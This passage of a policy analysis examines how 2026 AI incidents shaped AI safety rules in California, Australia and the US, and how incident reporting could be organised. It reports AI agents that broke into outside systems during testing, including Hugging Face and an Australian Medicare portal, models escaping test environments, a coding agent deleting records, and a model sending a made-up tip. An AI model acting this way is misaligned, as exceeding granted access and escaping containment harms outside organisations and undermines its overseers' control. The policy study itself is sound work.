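OpenAI opposed Californian AI safety legislation in 2024, but by August 2026 it wanted SB 53 strengthened. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes its proposal to require monitoring of models in training or testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches, but probably not the takeover of the German wiki, where agents wrote on public pages. The quoted proposal also concerns monitoring, which a company can do without telling the state what it finds.

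In a statement to CalMatters, Anthropic welcomed the November report for advancing the discussion of independent evaluation but did not endorse the 48-hour deadline or the shutdown power. The statement came from Tino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, who helped lead the expert group behind SB 53 before joining the company.

### Which information moved policy

Individual cases had the most influence on timing. In Australia, ministers went from defending existing agencies in July to promising a new regulator in November, and the breach is the obvious explanation. The harm was minor, as Albanese said, but the case mattered because an AI agent had broken into a government system unprompted and OpenAI had taken weeks to tell anyone.

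Database trends seem to have mattered much less. Help Net Security had reported by April 2026 that the AI Incident Database's annual count had risen by more than half and that the OECD's monthly count had reached 435, but Newsom's order mentions neither figure. The announcement of the November recommendations, reproduced by Random Lengths News, refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped tests and exploited outside platforms. That is a rough tally of one kind of event, and it does not show whether AI in general is becoming more harmful.

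California's SB 53 shows that governments can act before something goes wrong. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and then convened experts, who reported in June 2025. Their evidence included tests in which models deceived people or outperformed most virologists (TIME, *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*). Their recommendations included mandatory incident reporting by developers and a government-run reporting system like those in aviation and healthcare (Mondaq, *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*). Newsom signed SB 53 a little over three months later, and in a 2026 order he credited the report as the basis for the law. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws.

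Many of the ideas California took up in 2026 also came from earlier work. The 2024 bill would have required outside audits and a kill switch. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) points out that Newsom was now seeking advice on measures he had vetoed. The incidents made these old proposals politically possible, and having them already probably helps explain how the state could produce a plan in two months.

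Foresight had less effect in Australia. GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026) covered the first publication by the country's AI Safety Institute, which was about the risks of agents interacting across organisations. The article appeared on 12 August. By then, OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach but had not told Australia. The institute was studying roughly the right technology, but it did not know that an agent had already broken into a government portal.

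Vivid cases are not always enough to produce binding rules either. The US federal government saw the same incidents and mostly chose voluntary measures. AI Central's *Profitable Panic* describes an accord that President Trump signed with six AI company leaders on 29 September, which he called "morally binding" but which had no enforcement mechanism. Politics may explain much of the difference. Newsom is a likely presidential candidate who was criticising Washington for inaction, and Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown as a conspiracy.

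It is also hard to separate the effect of the incidents from that of other pressures. In the weeks before Newsom's order, a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction, and the company's chief executive called for slower development. Australia and California are also both cases where the government acted. A fair test of what changes policy would include governments that saw the same news and did nothing, but those are much harder to find in the record.

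### Acting too early and waiting too long

Singer and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too soon may lock in a poor policy, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm.

AI Central argues against acting on publicity, because the autumn's incidents proved less serious on closer inspection. For example, an Anthropic model under test sent a made-up tip to a website about unsolved murders in Philadelphia, but a spam filter caught it. The press covers such events much as it covers plane crashes, and doesn't report the far larger number of uneventful uses. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats headlines as a measure of how often AI fails. It is a weaker reason to do nothing, because a harmless event can still reveal an ability or a missing safeguard that would matter elsewhere.

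Attention to one kind of harm can also reduce attention to others. California's November recommendations deal only with catastrophic risk and, as CalMatters notes, leave out discrimination, job losses and threats to children's mental health. Unfair credit decisions, which seldom reach incident databases, are unlikely to trigger an emergency order, however many people they affect. The experts who worked on the recommendations argue that accredited auditors could later test for other harms.

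Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) reports the experts' finding that data on how common and severe AI harms are remain limited for the vast majority of risks. For some risks, waiting for more years of data will not help much. If an AI catastrophe had a 1% chance of happening each year, ten years would pass without one about 90% of the time. At 10% a year, ten years would still pass without one about 35% of the time. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence that the annual risk was 1% rather than 10%, and the AI systems in use at the end of it would be very different from those at the start.

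Officials who worry about rare catastrophes have to rely on earlier events that could lead to one, such as AI systems escaping from test environments. Even a good count of escapes does not show how many would end in disaster, so someone has to judge that. A wrong judgement does less harm when the government can reverse the measure. If the alarm proves false, a temporary suspension does less damage than a permanent ban, and a reporting duty produces evidence that can later justify repealing it. SB 53 provides for a modest form of review. The Governor of California (2025) said when signing it that the state's technology department would recommend updates to the law every year.

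### What practitioners want from incident data

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* reports on interviews conducted between January and April 2026 with 42 AI risk and safety professionals from industry, government, civil society and academia. Participants wanted to know which harms were becoming more frequent or severe, and which of them were relevant to their work. They expected to use the answers for government research and advocacy, for justifying spending on AI governance, and for updating the EU's code of practice.

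The researchers also surveyed 44 people. Ninety per cent rated the project's aims as "needed" or "greatly needed", 80% said they would apply its methods themselves, and 95% said they would use other people's results if the methods were sound.

These figures probably overstate demand among officials generally. The researchers sought out people who already worked on AI risk, and 29 of the 44 had also taken part in the interviews the team was using to design the method. Respondents who agreed to use sound results also weren't committing to do so. The interviews are more informative than the percentages, but they took place before the summer's breaches, and interviewees might now put more emphasis on fast warnings.

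Trends can help officials choose between measures. The same paper suggests limiting access or deployment when harm is rising because use is growing, and addressing the mechanism behind the harm when each use is becoming more harmful. In the coding example, use doubled and an update made one agent worse, so a limit on all coding agents would have restricted many products that had not changed.

Choosing the right repair also requires knowing the cause. Marko Grobelnik, Slovenia's digital champion at the European Commission, complained at a summit in New Delhi that current monitoring systems have no "notion of causality" (Business Standard, 2026). The institute could have learned from a trend that deletions per task were rising, but it needed a test to find the rule about temporary folders.

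### Who should receive the reports

McGregor advises governments to start by collecting AI security incidents. Governments have shared information about software vulnerabilities for decades, and companies generally accept that this helps them too. Collecting data on harm is politically much harder because it can expose powerful companies to lawsuits. The US consumer product safety agency had to fight for its authority to publish data on hazardous products, and that authority is still contested. McGregor sees some promise in H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in June 2026. The bill begins with definitions and voluntary reporting, and it covers safety as well as security.

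Starting with security is practical but narrow. A collection limited to attacks and intrusions might reject the coding agent's deletions, because nobody attacked anything and the agent had permission to change the files. Security staff can also miss what an incident reveals about AI, as Services Australia did with the Medicare breach. A security agency that collects AI incidents would need a rule for passing them to people who study AI.

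An investigation agency would find the causes of incidents instead of gathering reports. Dixon and Frase proposed an independent board for the most significant incidents, similar to the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents but does not regulate airlines. Australia's new regulator would both evaluate models and punish companies, which could make companies less candid, though protection for timely reports should reduce that problem. California keeps the roles further apart, because its emergency services office receives reports and its attorney general seeks penalties. An investigation agency would be expensive and could examine only a few cases a year in depth.

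A shared reporting format would cost less and could work alongside either institution. At the New Delhi summit, Elham Tabassi, a former chief AI adviser at the US standards institute NIST, called for standard definitions and argued that a flexible standard could serve several legal systems. According to McGregor, the OECD's common framework has already led the standards bodies ISO and ETSI to begin work on AI incidents. If a faulty agent deleted records at one hospital in each of five countries, each government would see an isolated accident. A computer could match the five reports in seconds if they all recorded the product and version in the same way and someone were allowed to see them all.

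Getting permission to share is harder, especially between rivals. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel would probably be most valuable in an emergency. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power company's network during a test, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Chinese officials could easily mistake it for a state attack. Quickly telling them which system was responsible and how to block it might prevent retaliation.

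China would have to decide whether to believe the message, since a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. Technical details that Chinese engineers could check against their own logs would make the message more credible, but those details might also reveal what the American model can do. Both governments therefore have a reason to report late or vaguely. They could test the channel on minor incidents first, which would give each side some record of the other's honesty before a serious incident.
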